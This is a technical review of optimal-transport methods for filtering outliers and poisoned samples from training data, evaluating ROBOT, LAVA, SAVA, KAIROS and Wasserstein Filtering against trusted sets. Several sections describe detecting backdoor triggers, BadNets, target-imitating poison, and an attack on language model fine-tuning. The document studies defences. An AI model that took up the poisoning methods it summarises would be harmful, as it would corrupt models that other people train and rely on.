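ROBOT can reduce a sample's weight to zero because its penalty is the same for every unit of weight removed. Other penalties tend to partly reduce the weights of many samples instead. The 2020 paper by Balaji and colleagues on robust transport limits the change in weights with the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes, each divided by the original weight. Removing a sample with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1 to the divergence. Halving the weights of two such samples removes the same total weight but adds only 0.05. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the chi-squared method rarely brought weights to zero, so the user also had to choose a threshold below which a sample counts as an outlier.

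A common form of unbalanced transport uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, which never reduces a weight to zero. A sample with dual potential f keeps a fraction e<sup>−f/τ</sup> of its mass, where τ is the strength of the penalty. With f = 10 and τ = 2, the sample keeps 0.7%.

In a small test with 800 good digits and 200 outliers, Mukherjee and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.86 for ROBOT. Balaji and colleagues' method scored 0.80, which is again the accuracy of a filter that flags nothing. ROBOT ran in 6 seconds, while the other method took almost an hour.

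Nakamura, Bao and Sugiyama (2022), in *Robust computation of optimal transport by β-potential regularization*, change the smoothing rather than the penalty on weights. In Sinkhorn's algorithm, where λ is again the amount of smoothing, the starting entries exp(−C<sub>ij</sub>/λ) are positive at any distance, so even the most remote outlier receives some mass. Nakamura and colleagues replace the entropy with a function called the β-potential, which changes the starting entries to

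$$\Big(1-\frac{(\beta-1)\,C_{ij}}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/(\beta-1)}$$

and sets them to zero when the bracket is negative. With their settings of β = 1.2 and λ = 2, every pair with a cost of 10 or more starts at exactly zero.

The algorithm then adjusts rows and columns in turn, as Sinkhorn's does. If it ran to the end, it would have to send mass to every sample, including the outliers, so Nakamura and colleagues stop it early. They prove that a training sample whose cost to every trusted sample is at least z receives no mass if the number of rounds T satisfies

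$$T<\frac{\frac{z}{\lambda}(\beta-1)-1}{(1/m)^{\beta-1}+(1/n)^{\beta-1}},$$

where m and n are the sizes of the two datasets. With 10,000 samples in each and z = 20, the limit is 3.2, so the algorithm can run for three rounds. The trusted samples form the rows of the matrix and the training samples form the columns, and a column of zeros marks an outlier.

Early stopping also makes the distance more stable. When Nakamura and colleagues added ten widely scattered points to a set of 500, the distance computed by Sinkhorn's algorithm rose from 50.7 to 92.2, while the distance from their early-stopped method only changed from 50.1 to 50.0.

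### Digits among clothes

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with Balaji and colleagues' method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. The trusted set had 1,000 of these images. The data to be filtered had another 950, and 50 handwritten digits from MNIST as outliers. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Outliers caught | Good images kept | Running time |
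|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | 89.0% | 67.0% | 820 seconds |
| β-potential | 96.6% | 88.0% | 6 seconds |

The β-potential filter caught about 48 of the 50 digits but also removed about 114 good images, so about seven in ten of the images it removed were good. Balaji and colleagues' method caught 44 or 45 digits and removed about 314 good images. The share of outliers it caught also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

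A larger test used 9,500 images of clothes and 500 of digits as training data, with a trusted set of 10,000 images of clothes. It included ROBOT and a much simpler rule without transport, which flags a training image if its distance to the nearest trusted image is above a threshold. Each filter's threshold was a percentile of distances within the trusted data. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

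| Filter and percentile | Digits caught, of 500 | Good images removed, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest trusted image, 97.5th | 421 | 341 |
| Nearest trusted image, 95th | 464 | 697 |
| β-potential, 99th | 461 | 406 |
| ROBOT, 99th | 497 | 1,445 |

The simple rule comes fairly close to the β-potential filter, possibly because the guarantee on zero columns also depends on the nearest trusted sample, which must be at least z away. The transport calculation still improves the result, as the β-potential filter removed roughly 290 fewer good images while catching about the same number of digits.

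ROBOT caught almost every digit but removed 15% of the good images, ten times the rate in the original paper's test with MNIST. Its rule for setting the cap evidently doesn't give the same error rate on every dataset. The task is also easy, since handwritten digits and clothes look very different even in raw pixels.

### Outliers that are cheap to move

Robust transport treats a sample as an outlier if it must move far to match the other set. Fatras (2022), in *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers*, objects that some bad samples move less far than the good ones. The paper's example compares wolf photographs with dog photographs. A dog mislabelled as a wolf lies close to the dogs, so a plan that drops the mass that must move far keeps the mislabelled dog and may drop real wolves.

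In a two-dimensional example, each dataset has 75 samples, including six remote outliers and four outliers close to the other dataset. As Fatras relaxes the rule that all mass must move, unbalanced transport first drops the remote outliers and then the good samples, until it moves only the four nearby outliers. Relaxing the rule therefore protects against remote outliers but gives nearby ones more influence.

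The same thing happened with images of the digit 1. One set had 1,700 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and 300 outliers from MNIST, and the other had 1,700 images from MNIST. Ordinary transport and partial transport both moved all 300 outliers.

Fatras's remedy is to train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a sample comes from. If the classifier assigns a sample to the other dataset, the method treats it as an outlier and either removes its weight or increases the penalty for moving it. An ordinary classifier memorises the outliers along with their labels, so Fatras trains this one to make the same prediction when an image changes slightly. Trained this way, it found nearly all the outliers in the digit test.

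This remedy doesn't carry over well to filtering with a trusted set. The classifier needs the good samples in the two datasets to be different, as wolves and dogs are, but a good trusted set looks just like the good training data. Fatras acknowledges that the method can make results worse when the two datasets overlap. But the objection still applies to filtering. If the trusted images come from a studio and the good training images from phones, a bad sample that resembles a studio image doesn't have to be moved as far as most of the good ones.

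### LAVA and the cost of a label

A mislabelled dog can also pass unnoticed because the cost table contains only distances between features. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, include the labels. LAVA, short for learning-agnostic data valuation, gives every training sample a value based on its effect on the distance to the trusted set. The cost of moving a training sample with features x<sub>t</sub> and label y<sub>t</sub> to a trusted sample with features x<sub>v</sub> and label y<sub>v</sub> is

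$$C=d(x_t,x_v)+c\,W\big(\mu_t(\cdot|y_t),\,\mu_v(\cdot|y_v)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary distance between features. The second is a transport distance between the training samples labelled y<sub>t</sub> and the trusted samples labelled y<sub>v</sub>, and c sets its weight. This term is needed because labels have no natural distance, and it makes two labels close when their images look alike.

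Suppose cats have a feature value near 0 and dogs a value near 10, and a training image at 9.8 has the label "cat". If this image is moved to a trusted dog at 10, the difference in features adds only about 0.2 to the transport cost, but with c = 1 the mismatch between the labels adds about 10, for a total of 10.2. If it is moved to a trusted cat instead, the labels match but the difference in features adds about 9.8. The wrong label therefore leads to a high transport cost in both cases.

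The method then works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the trusted set and use its output as the features of every image.
2. Compute the transport distance between every pair of label groups, and use it to fill in the cost table.
3. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm and read off the dual potential f<sub>i</sub> of each training sample.
4. Compute each sample's calibrated gradient, which is its potential minus the average potential of the other training samples.
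5. Rank the samples by this gradient and remove those with the highest gradients first.

The calibrated gradient is

$$f_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}f_j .$$

It is the rate at which the distance changes when sample i gains weight and the other samples each lose a little to keep the total at one. The subtraction cancels the unknown constant in the potentials but doesn't affect the ranking.

In the earlier comparison of 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 with 0, 1, 2, 3, each potential equals the sample's own value. The calibrated gradient of the 10 is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and those of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −4, −2.75, −1.5 and −0.25. The 10 has a weight of 0.2, so removing it should lower W1 by 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7. W1 starts at 1.7 and does fall to zero. Removing the 0 should raise W1 by 0.8, to 2.5, and it does.

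The gradient is generally exact only for small changes in a sample's weight. Just and colleagues found that it was exact for changes of about 5% to 25% of that weight, and that the error was still small when they removed or duplicated the whole sample.

They justify the ranking with an upper bound. If the model's output changes by at most ε per unit of feature distance and the loss changes by at most k per unit of output, then

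$$\text{loss on trusted data}\ \le\ \text{loss on training data}+k\epsilon\,W_C+\text{an error term},$$

where W<sub>C</sub> is the distance with labels included. The error term is small if nearby training and trusted samples usually have the same label. Reducing the distance lowers the limit on the loss but not necessarily the loss itself.

### What LAVA catches

Just and colleagues tested LAVA on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The table's last column shows the share of bad images a user would catch by removing the same number of images at random.

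| Corruption | Bad images | Trusted images | Images removed | Bad images caught | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a square trigger | 2,500 (5%) | 10,000 | 10,000 | at least 80% | 20% |
| Poison that imitates one cat | 50 (0.1%) | 10,000 | 11,000 | 80% | 22% |
| White noise | 12,500 (25%) | 10,000 | under 15,000 | 100% | under 30% |
| Shuffled labels | 12,500 (25%) | 2,000 | 25,000 | 80% | 50% |

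White noise was the easiest to find, because it moves an image far in feature space. At least five in six of the images LAVA removed were noisy. Shuffled labels were much harder to find. With 2,000 trusted images, the user had to throw out half of the dataset to find 80% of them. The best of the other valuation methods compared needed 10,000 trusted images to do as well.

The backdoored images carried a small square and the label "airplane". Just and colleagues attribute the detection to the label-aware cost. A ship image with the square and the label "airplane" differs greatly from trusted airplanes in its features and from trusted ships in its label. Even so, the first 10,000 images removed included up to 8,000 good ones.

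The attack may have pushed some of those good images up the ranking. If all 2,500 poisoned images came from other classes, about 15% of the training images had the label "airplane". In a trusted set with ten equal classes, the share is only 10%, so the transport plan had to move some of the airplane mass to images with other labels. That raises the potential of every image labelled "airplane", including the real airplanes.

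The poisoning attack blended one particular cat from the test set into 50 images of frogs, without changing their labels, so that the trained model would classify the cat as a frog. LAVA removed more than a fifth of the dataset to catch 40 of the 50, so fewer than one in 250 of the removed images was poisoned. The removal lowered the model's confidence that the cat was a frog to below 40%. For an attack this small, LAVA's ranking is much better than chance but far too coarse to isolate the poisoned images.

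In another experiment, Just and colleagues took one class out of the task and spread its images over the other classes as irrelevant data. The detection rate depended heavily on the classes involved. For the first 500 images, it was 94% when deer were hidden among trucks and 46% when cats were hidden among dogs.

### Working in batches with SAVA

LAVA has to store a transport cost for every pair of training and trusted samples. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, calculate that a 100,000 × 100,000 table of these costs needs at least 74 GB of memory. Comparing a million training samples with 10,000 trusted ones takes the same amount.

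SAVA divides both datasets into batches and works at two levels:

1. Compute the label-aware transport between every training batch and every trusted batch, and keep each distance and its potentials.
2. Treat each batch as a single point, use the distances from step 1 as costs, and find the cheapest plan for moving training batches to trusted batches.
3. Score each training sample by adding up its calibrated gradients against all the trusted batches, weighted by how much mass the plan in step 2 sends to each.

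Splitting a million training samples and 10,000 trusted ones into batches of 1,000 gives 10,000 pairs of batches, each a small transport problem. Each problem needs a table of a million transport costs, which takes up about 8 MB. Kessler and colleagues report that SAVA performs about as well as LAVA and can handle datasets a hundred times larger.

Batching also adds randomness. A class that makes up 10% of the data appears about 100 times in a batch of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If a batch contains 115 airplanes, some of them have to move to another label, and all the airplanes in that batch score higher than identical images in other batches.

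Kessler and colleagues also correct one of LAVA's theorems. Just and colleagues claim that the difference between two samples' exact gradients can be recovered from the smoothed solution, so Sinkhorn's algorithm preserves the exact ranking. Their proof assumes that the two prices f<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>j</sub> exactly match the cost for every pair of samples, but unsmoothed transport guarantees this only for pairs between which the plan moves mass. LAVA's ranking is therefore an approximation whose quality depends on the smoothing.

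Slicing could save memory here, but Kessler and colleagues say it may not suit the task because valuation needs the gradient of the distance rather than the distance itself. The need for a gradient doesn't rule slicing out, since SlicedWF differentiates a sliced distance with respect to the sample weights. The label term is probably the bigger problem, because slicing projects features onto random lines, and a table of distances between labels has no coordinates to project.

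### A rival's tests

The most direct criticism of LAVA comes from *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method. KAIROS uses maximum mean discrepancy instead of optimal transport. It scores a training sample by its average similarity to the trusted samples minus its average similarity to the other training samples, and adds a term for the sample's label, computed with a classifier trained on the trusted set.

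Zhu and colleagues argue that LAVA's scores can be arbitrary because several sets of dual potentials may be optimal for the same two datasets. They also say that LAVA omits a term for how the potentials change when a sample gains weight. Cuturi and Doucet's result implies that neither objection applies where the potential is unique up to a constant. The smoothing in Sinkhorn's algorithm ensures this uniqueness, but it moves the potentials away from the exact ones.

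How well LAVA predicts the effect of removing a whole sample matters more in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, only 60 of LAVA's top 100 samples were in the true top 100, while KAIROS got 99 right for its own distance. The comparison measures how faithfully each method follows its distance, and a faithful ranking is useful only if that distance separates good samples from bad.

They also tested detection, usually with 10,000 training samples and 300 trusted ones. In CIFAR-10 with 3% poisoned images, LAVA did poorly against BadNets, a well-known backdoor attack. Against poison that imitates a target image, it was slightly better than KAIROS at the start of the ranking. In the news dataset AG News with 10% poisoned texts, LAVA did poorly when the trigger was a style of writing, but about as well as KAIROS on an attack on language model fine-tuning. When 20% of the labels in the image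 dataset STL-10 were wrong, removing the samples that LAVA ranked lowest did not improve the trained model.

The backdoor results seem to contradict those of Just and colleagues, but Zhu and colleagues used a different trigger, a lower poison rate, a fifth as many training images and about 3% as many trusted images. Nobody has published a test that changes only one of these, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to LAVA and how much to the small trusted set.

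### When the trusted set is small

Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set in one experiment on IMDB film reviews, after replacing random words in 20% of the texts. They removed the 20% of reviews with the lowest values and measured what share of those was corrupted. Removing reviews at random would give 0.20. LAVA needed 9,000 trusted reviews to reach 0.77, while KAIROS needed 30. Just and colleagues report that LAVA still beat the other valuation methods in their comparison when all of them had only 500 trusted images. That comparison predates KAIROS, so the two results don't conflict.

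Transport needs many trusted samples because it matches individual points. With 50,000 training samples and 500 trusted ones, each trusted sample receives the mass of 100 training samples, many of which lie some distance away. Good samples then have to move farther, so bad ones stand out less. A small trusted set also makes the features worse if the user trains the feature network on it, as Just and colleagues did in their main tests.

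Small trusted sets also tend to miss rare cases. If a real case makes up 0.1% of the data, the 50,000 training samples contain about 50 examples, but a random trusted set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case all 50 look like outliers. If the trusted set contains exactly one, the case makes up 0.2% of that set, twice its real share, and the transport plan has to match other training samples to it to make up the difference.

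### When it is shifted or contaminated

A trusted set can be clean and still differ from the good training data, for example because it comes from another year or another camera. Suppose the training values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, all correct, and the trusted values are each one lower, at −1, 0, 1 and 2. Moving every training value down by one gives a transport distance of 1, and each training value's potential is again the value itself. Filtering by LAVA's ranking would therefore remove the 3 first, although it is as correct as the others.

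ROBOT can make the same mistake. If the cap is 3, the cheapest plan leaves 0, 1 and 2 where they are and sends the 3 to the −1, because the capped cost of that one long move is less than the total cost of four short ones. The move's original distance is 4, which exceeds the cap, so the filter flags the 3 even though a trusted sample lies only one unit away. A shift much smaller than the cap can therefore make the filter remove good samples at one edge of the data.

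A difference in proportions has a similar effect. If cats and dogs each make up half of the training set, but 70% of the trusted set is cats, a fifth of the training mass has to move from dogs to cats. If cats and dogs are farther apart than the cap, ROBOT deletes that mass, removing 40% of the dogs. Just and colleagues assume that the trusted set represents the task the model will perform. A user can at least check the class proportions before filtering.

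Errors in the trusted set can hide errors in the training data. Suppose both sets contain the values 1, 2 and 10, and both 10s are wrong. Each value has an identical match in the other set, so no transport filter can detect the error. Because a trusted set is small, each error in it can hide many in the training data. With 500 trusted and 50,000 training samples, one poisoned trusted image can be matched at zero distance to 100 identical poisoned training images.

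An error in the trusted set can also make a good training sample look bad. If the training values are 1, 2 and 3 and the trusted values are 1, 2 and 10, ROBOT with a cap of 4 matches the 3 to the 10 and flags the 3 because the distance between them, 7, exceeds the cap.

Mukherjee and colleagues give a version of ROBOT that allows for outliers in both datasets. It can change the weights in either one, with the same penalty for each. In this example, moving the weight of the training 3 incurs exactly the same penalty as moving the weight of the trusted 10, so the method gives no basis for treating one rather than the other as the outlier.

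The dual potentials can be used to partly check the trusted set. Sinkhorn's algorithm also produces a potential for each trusted sample, and Just and colleagues define a calibrated gradient for those samples. A user could inspect the trusted samples with the highest gradients before filtering the training data. This would expose the stray 10 if the training set has nothing like it, but not if the same error appears in both sets.

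## Telling real extremes from corruption

A small trusted set often contains no example of a rare case. Without a trusted set, a filter can judge a sample only by how far it lies from the others and how many samples lie near it, and real extremes and errors can look identical on both measures. Published experiments show that the outcome then depends heavily on the user's settings, and theoretical results show that some cases cannot be decided from the data alone.

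### Three groups and one threshold

Pallage and Lesage-Landry test SWAD on two-dimensional data merged from three normal distributions of different sizes: a majority group, a minority group, and clear outliers. They vary only ε, the transport distance at which a comparison counts as a vote against a sample.

| ε | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The clear outliers | Both groups |
| 0.05 | The outliers and the minority group | The majority group |
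| 0.01 | Everything except the core of the majority | The samples nearest its centre |

The calculation does not use the names of the groups. If the minority group were a batch of faulty readings, ε = 0.05 would be the right setting and ε = 0.1 would leave them in the data.

A user has to choose among these outcomes by tuning ε, usually by picking the setting with the lowest average validation error. That average can hide the removal of a small group from the training data. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of the validation data and the model's error is 10 on everyone. With a stricter filter, the error falls to 9.5 on the majority and triples to 30 on the minority. The average is then 0.98 × 9.5 + 0.02 × 30 = 9.91, which is below 10, so the user would pick the stricter filter.

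### Peak hours in Montréal

The Montréal electricity data contain an obvious error, the 32.2 MWh reading, and some rare real events. Pallage and colleagues explain that Hilo, the division of the utility Hydro-Québec that runs the scheme, may call up to 30 events a year, plus up to 10 more for customers testing the local version. An event typically lasts four hours, in the morning or the evening. At that length, events take up at most 160 hours a year, or less than 2% of the year.

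These hours are unusual mainly in context. A substation might record the same consumption on a mild spring day, but not on a freezing evening unless customers had been asked to turn down their heating. A detector that compares each hour with its nearest neighbours could flag such an hour. SWAD and FEAD are poor at finding local outliers, so they could leave this real data in place. The workshop paper described the filter as removing clear errors "while avoiding" the rare events, and the later paper changed this to "hopefully avoiding" them.

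Consumption alone separates the error from the real events. The impossible reading is more than 31,000 kWh from every normal hour, while normal hours at the busiest substation are at most about 500 kWh apart. Any distance threshold between those figures removes the error and keeps the events. A simple upper limit on consumption would do the same.

Once the filter uses other features too, the separation depends on how they are scaled. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 turns the impossible reading into 1 and squeezes normal consumption into the bottom 2% of the range. The dataset also has a flag that is 1 during an event and 0 otherwise, so an event hour differs from an ordinary hour by 1 in the flag, about as much as the impossible reading differs from normal readings in consumption. Under FEAD, the two would be about equally distant from ordinary hours.

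Dividing each feature by its standard deviation works better for this error, putting it more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. But it also moves rare events far from ordinary data. A flag that is 1 for a share q of the hours has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so an event hour lies 7.5 standard deviations from an ordinary one when q is 1.8%, and 32 when q is 0.1%. A meter fault of five standard deviations would look less suspicious than either. Pallage and Lesage-Landry don't describe the scaling they used for their forecast.

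That forecast of hourly consumption at each substation comes from a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The model and FEAD were tuned on data from before 15 December 2023, then tested on the following four months, with a new model trained each week. The mean absolute errors were 20.5 and 17.9 kWh at the two smaller substations, where consumption ran from about 50 to 300 kWh, and 41.2 kWh at the busiest.

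These results don't show whether filtering helped, because neither paper includes a forecast from unfiltered data. The two papers report the same errors to five decimal places, although the workshop paper attributes the filtering to SWAD and the later one to FEAD. The numbers probably come from a single run.

The papers also don't give separate errors for event hours. Even if all 160 possible hours fell in the test season, they would make up only 5.4% of it, so doubling their error from 20 to 40 kWh would raise the average by only about 1 kWh. In a separate analysis in both papers, which used a set of boosted decision trees instead, the event flags had almost no effect on predictions overall but sometimes changed an individual prediction strongly, which suggests that event hours need their own check.

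### What Wasserstein Filtering removes from clean data

Wasserstein Filtering always removes the share α of samples that the user sets, even when the dataset is clean. It searches for the samples whose removal shifts the dataset most, as measured by W1. If the dataset is clean, removing those samples does more damage by that measure than, or at least as much as, removing any other set of the same size.

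Xu and colleagues don't work out which clean samples their criterion selects, but the calculation is short for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Removing the top α leaves values between 0 and 1 − α. All the mass moves in the same direction, so the shift equals the change in the mean:

$$\frac12-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Removing α/2 from each end instead leaves the mean unchanged. The value at rank t, where t runs from 0 to 1, moves by α|t − 1/2|, for an average shift of α/4. Cutting a slice of width α out of the middle also gives an average shift of α/4. The largest possible average shift is α/2, so the exact filter removes one whole tail and leaves the other intact.

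With 1,000 such values and α = 5%, it discards either the 50 highest, which lowers the mean from 0.5 to about 0.475, or the 50 lowest, which raises it to about 0.525. Removing 50 values at random would typically shift the data about a tenth as much.

The shape of the data affects the choice. These are the shifts for α = 5%, calculated in the same way:

| Clean data | One tail removed | Half from each tail |
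|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.109 | 0.081 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.324 | 0.390 |

Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom has such heavy tails that the two-sided cut is larger than the one-sided cut. For the lighter-tailed distributions, the one-sided cut is larger, and it biases the data more than ordinary trimming from both ends would. SinkWF and SlicedWF may reduce this bias when they average several runs, since some runs could trim the left tail and others the right.

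A few errors can also determine which tail the filter cuts. With 990 correct values spread between 0 and 1, ten errors at 5, and α set to 5%, the filter removes the ten errors and has forty removals left. Removing the forty highest correct values would bring the total shift to 0.065, compared with 0.057 for the forty lowest. The filter chooses the larger shift, so it removes the genuine extremes on the same side as the errors. In a dataset containing only electricity consumption, one impossibly high reading and a generous α would lead the filter to remove the highest real peaks.

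Small groups of real samples are even more at risk of being removed. If 950 samples lie near 0 and 50 real ones lie near 10, the filter at α = 5% removes all 50. Because the filter selects samples for removal jointly, it finds tight clusters of errors that filters testing one sample at a time can miss, but it also finds tight clusters of real samples.

### Resilience and the guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that the damage has a limit under certain conditions. The limit depends on a property called resilience. A distribution μ is (ρ, α)-resilient if removing any share of its mass up to α, and rescaling what is left, shifts it by at most ρ:

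$$W_1(\mu,\mu')\le\rho\quad\text{whenever}\quad \mu'\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mu.$$

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest ρ is the α/2 found above. For a population with 95% of its members at 0 and 5% at 10, the smallest ρ at α = 5% is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, because the worst removal takes every member at 10.

The theorem also restricts the corruption. Xu and colleagues call their model Far Exclusion and Local Projection, or FELP. It lets an attacker replace up to a share α of the data and divides the replacements by distance:

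- Far outliers lie more than ρ from all the clean data. Some selection without any far outlier must shift the dataset more than every selection that keeps one.
- Near outliers lie within ρ of the clean data. It must be possible to move each of them at most ρ and land on clean data, without piling more mass on any spot than the clean data have there.

Under these conditions, the distance between the filtered data and the true distribution is at most a constant times ρ. With a finite sample, the bound also includes the usual error from estimating a distribution from n clean samples. The filter may keep the near outliers, but they do little harm because they are hard to tell from slightly displaced clean samples.

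The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the selection with the largest shift contains no far outliers. This is close to assuming that the filter works, and showing that the far outliers are gone then takes only a line. The theorem's contribution is a limit on the harm from everything else, including the good samples that the filter wrongly removes.

Adding up the terms in the proof gives an error bound of about 5.2ρ for α = 5% and up to 11ρ as α approaches one half. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, 5.2ρ is 0.13. Replacing the whole dataset with its midpoint would give an error of only 0.25, so the guarantee is weak in this case, although constants in such proofs are often far from tight. If every bad sample is a near one, the same lemmas bound the error from leaving the data unfiltered by 2ρ.

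Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, a class that allows heavy tails. In d dimensions, ρ is then on the order of σ√(dα). The square root already appears in one dimension, where a group with 5% of the mass can lie as far as 4.6σ from the rest before the variance exceeds σ². Losing that group shifts the data by 0.05 × 4.6σ = 0.23σ, close to σ√0.05. The error the theorem allows is therefore about as large as the shift caused by losing a distant minority group.

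### When two truths give the same data

Xu and colleagues prove that no filter can avoid some error. Their proof uses two populations that an attacker can make indistinguishable. In both, a share 1 − α is spread evenly between 0 and ρ/4. The remaining share α sits at −ρ/2 in one population and at +ρ/2 in the other. In either case, the attacker moves this small group to −ρ/4, which makes the two datasets identical.

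The two populations are αρ apart in W1, so any distribution a method returns is at least αρ/2 from one of them. The group moves ρ/4 in one case and 3ρ/4 in the other. Both count as near corruption, so even mild attacks can leave it unclear which population the data came from.

Xu and colleagues call their filter minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case error, up to a constant factor. At α = 5%, the upper bound on that error is about 5.2ρ, roughly 200 times the lower bound of 0.025ρ. The theorem assumes α is bounded away from zero, so the constant can absorb this gap. It also requires the number of dimensions to be at most a constant times 1/(α(1 − α²)), which is 20 at 5% contamination and about 7 at 15%. Xu and colleagues don't give that constant, so it isn't clear whether the result covers their 784-pixel images.

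The same reasoning applies to the running example of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Either the 10 is real and the true dataset has five values, or it is an error and the true dataset has four. These two datasets are 1.7 apart in W1, so any estimate is at least 0.85 away from one of them. Keeping the 10 risks an error of 1.7, and so does removing it. Halving its mass from 0.2 to 0.1 and sharing the removed mass equally among the other values gives an error of 0.85 in both cases.

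Halving the mass is the best choice only for minimizing the worst-case error. If the user has reason to believe that the 10 is 90% likely to be an error, removing it has an expected error of 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, much lower than the 0.85 from halving. That belief has to come from outside the data, for example from knowing how often the sensor fails.

### How far is far enough?

Xu and colleagues give an example that meets all their conditions. The clean data fill a cube of side 1. The attacker moves one thin slice of the cube to the opposite side, where it becomes a layer of near outliers, and squeezes a second slice into a single point at a distance L.

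The proof works only if L is very large. With unlimited data, one dimension and α = 5%, the printed formula requires L to exceed about 41. With n samples, L must grow in proportion to n√d. Ignoring constants, L must be more than 700 times the side of the cube for 500 samples in two dimensions, and almost two million times the side for 70,000 images of 784 pixels each.

The difficult case in the proof is a selection that keeps just one far outlier. A single sample has a weight of about 1/n, so an outlier at distance L changes the transport distance by about L/n. Ordinary differences within the cube could contribute at most about √d, so the proof requires L to exceed n√d.

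The filter doesn't need such distances. In the one-dimensional example with unlimited data, the best cut that removes the stray point beats the best cut that keeps it once L exceeds about 1.04, while the rest of the data end at 1.025. In the synthetic tests, SinkWF also found a cluster only about three units from the nearest half-circle. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but apparently far from necessary, so they are a poor guide to which outliers the filter will catch.

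### Assuming an even spread

The spectral filter of Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) has strong guarantees against the same attacker without the FELP conditions. According to Xu and colleagues, it instead requires the clean data to be isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. It also requires information about the spread of the clean data, which users rarely have.

The assumption matters because the filter searches for outliers along the direction of greatest variance. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker shifts 5% of the samples by 5 in one direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 2.2, so the filter finds the shifted samples. But if another feature naturally has a standard deviation of 10, the filter searches along that feature instead, because its variance is 100. It then misses the attack and removes real samples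 from both ends of that feature's range.

Even with similar variances, the outermost samples may be genuine. In Xu and colleagues' test with two circles and a hidden cluster, the spectral filter had an AUC-ROC of 0.42 at 5% contamination and 0.38 at 15%. Both scores are worse than guessing because the filter ranked clean samples on the outer circle as more suspicious than the corrupted samples inside it.

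Neither method has information about which extremes are real, so each relies on an assumption. The spectral filter depends on an assumption about the shape of the clean data, and Wasserstein Filtering depends on one about the geometry of the corruption. A user cannot check either assumption directly in a contaminated dataset.

### Masked digits and a diffusion model

Xu and colleagues also measured how filtering affects a trained model. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise step by step, on the 70,000 MNIST digits after masking some of them. The weak test used the quarter-image masks, and the strong test used the half-image masks. For the 0% contamination columns, they left every image intact but still set the filters to remove 5%.

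They scored the generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower scores are better. A pretrained network turns generated and real images into features, and the FID is the squared W2 distance between normal distributions fitted to the two sets of features.

| Mask and training data | FID, 0% | FID, 5% | FID, 15% | AUC-ROC, 5% | AUC-ROC, 15% | AUC-PR, 5% | AUC-PR, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
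| Quarter, unfiltered | 12.45 | 17.23 | 21.13 | – | – | – | – |
| Quarter, SlicedWF | 11.25 | 20.77 | 4.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quarter, SinkWF | 10.13 | 16.17 | 4.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Top half, unfiltered | 12.45 | 12.13 | 14.85 | – | – | – | – |
| Top half, SlicedWF | 13.27 | 20.77 | 4.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top half, SinkWF | 16.15 | 8.98 | 5.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

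Xu and colleagues stopped SinkMarg after 24 hours, so it has no scores. They conclude that filtering clean data has a negligible effect and that filtering at 15% contamination cuts the FID by a factor of three to four. The table supports these conclusions less strongly than it appears to.

At 0% contamination, no image has a mask, so the weak and strong versions use the same data. SinkWF nevertheless scores 10.13 in one, with a smoothing value λ of 0.01, and 16.15 in the other, with λ at 0.1. Four more clean-data results in the supplement, for the versions that project weights onto the cap, range from 8.94 to 15.77. All eight filtered runs average 12.7, close to the unfiltered 12.45, but individual runs typically differ from their average by two or three points, which is too much variation to detect a small effect of filtering.

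Xu and colleagues also infer that their filters don't discard valuable clean samples. But at a 5% setting, the filters discard 3,500 clean images, and the paper doesn't show which ones. The FID summarises all the images together, so it may change little even if the removed images are mostly unusual handwriting or mostly one digit.

The scores at 15% are hard to reconcile with the score for clean data. A perfect filter leaves 59,500 of the 70,000 images in the clean set intact, and the model trained on them scores 4.83, while the model trained on the full clean set scores 12.45. At 5%, a perfect filter leaves 66,500 of the same 70,000 images, but the score is 20.77, worse than the unfiltered score for either mask.

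Some scores also repeat exactly, with 20.77 appearing three times and 4.83 four times across the paper and its supplement. If Xu and colleagues corrupted the same images in each test, a perfect filter would leave identical datasets, and training with the same random seed would produce identical models. Each repeated score would then be the result of one training run listed several times, rather than independent confirmation.

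At 5%, better filtering doesn't correspond to better images. SinkWF has an AUC-PR of 0.94 on the half-image masks and an FID of 8.98, while SlicedWF ranks the samples perfectly but has a worse FID of 20.77. In the supplement, a projected version of SlicedWF has an AUC-PR of 0.97 on the quarter-image masks and an FID of 7.17.

The pattern within the 15% column is more convincing. Filters with an AUC-PR of 1.00 score between 4.20 and 5.04, one with 0.88 scores 7.63, and one with 0.33 scores 23.48, slightly worse than the unfiltered 21.13. This suggests removing masked images helps when there are many of them. Repeated training runs on each dataset, including the clean one, would show how much it helps. Even then, the test would cover only images with large blank areas, which are easy to tell from unusual but intact digits.

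### Keeping rare cases in the training set

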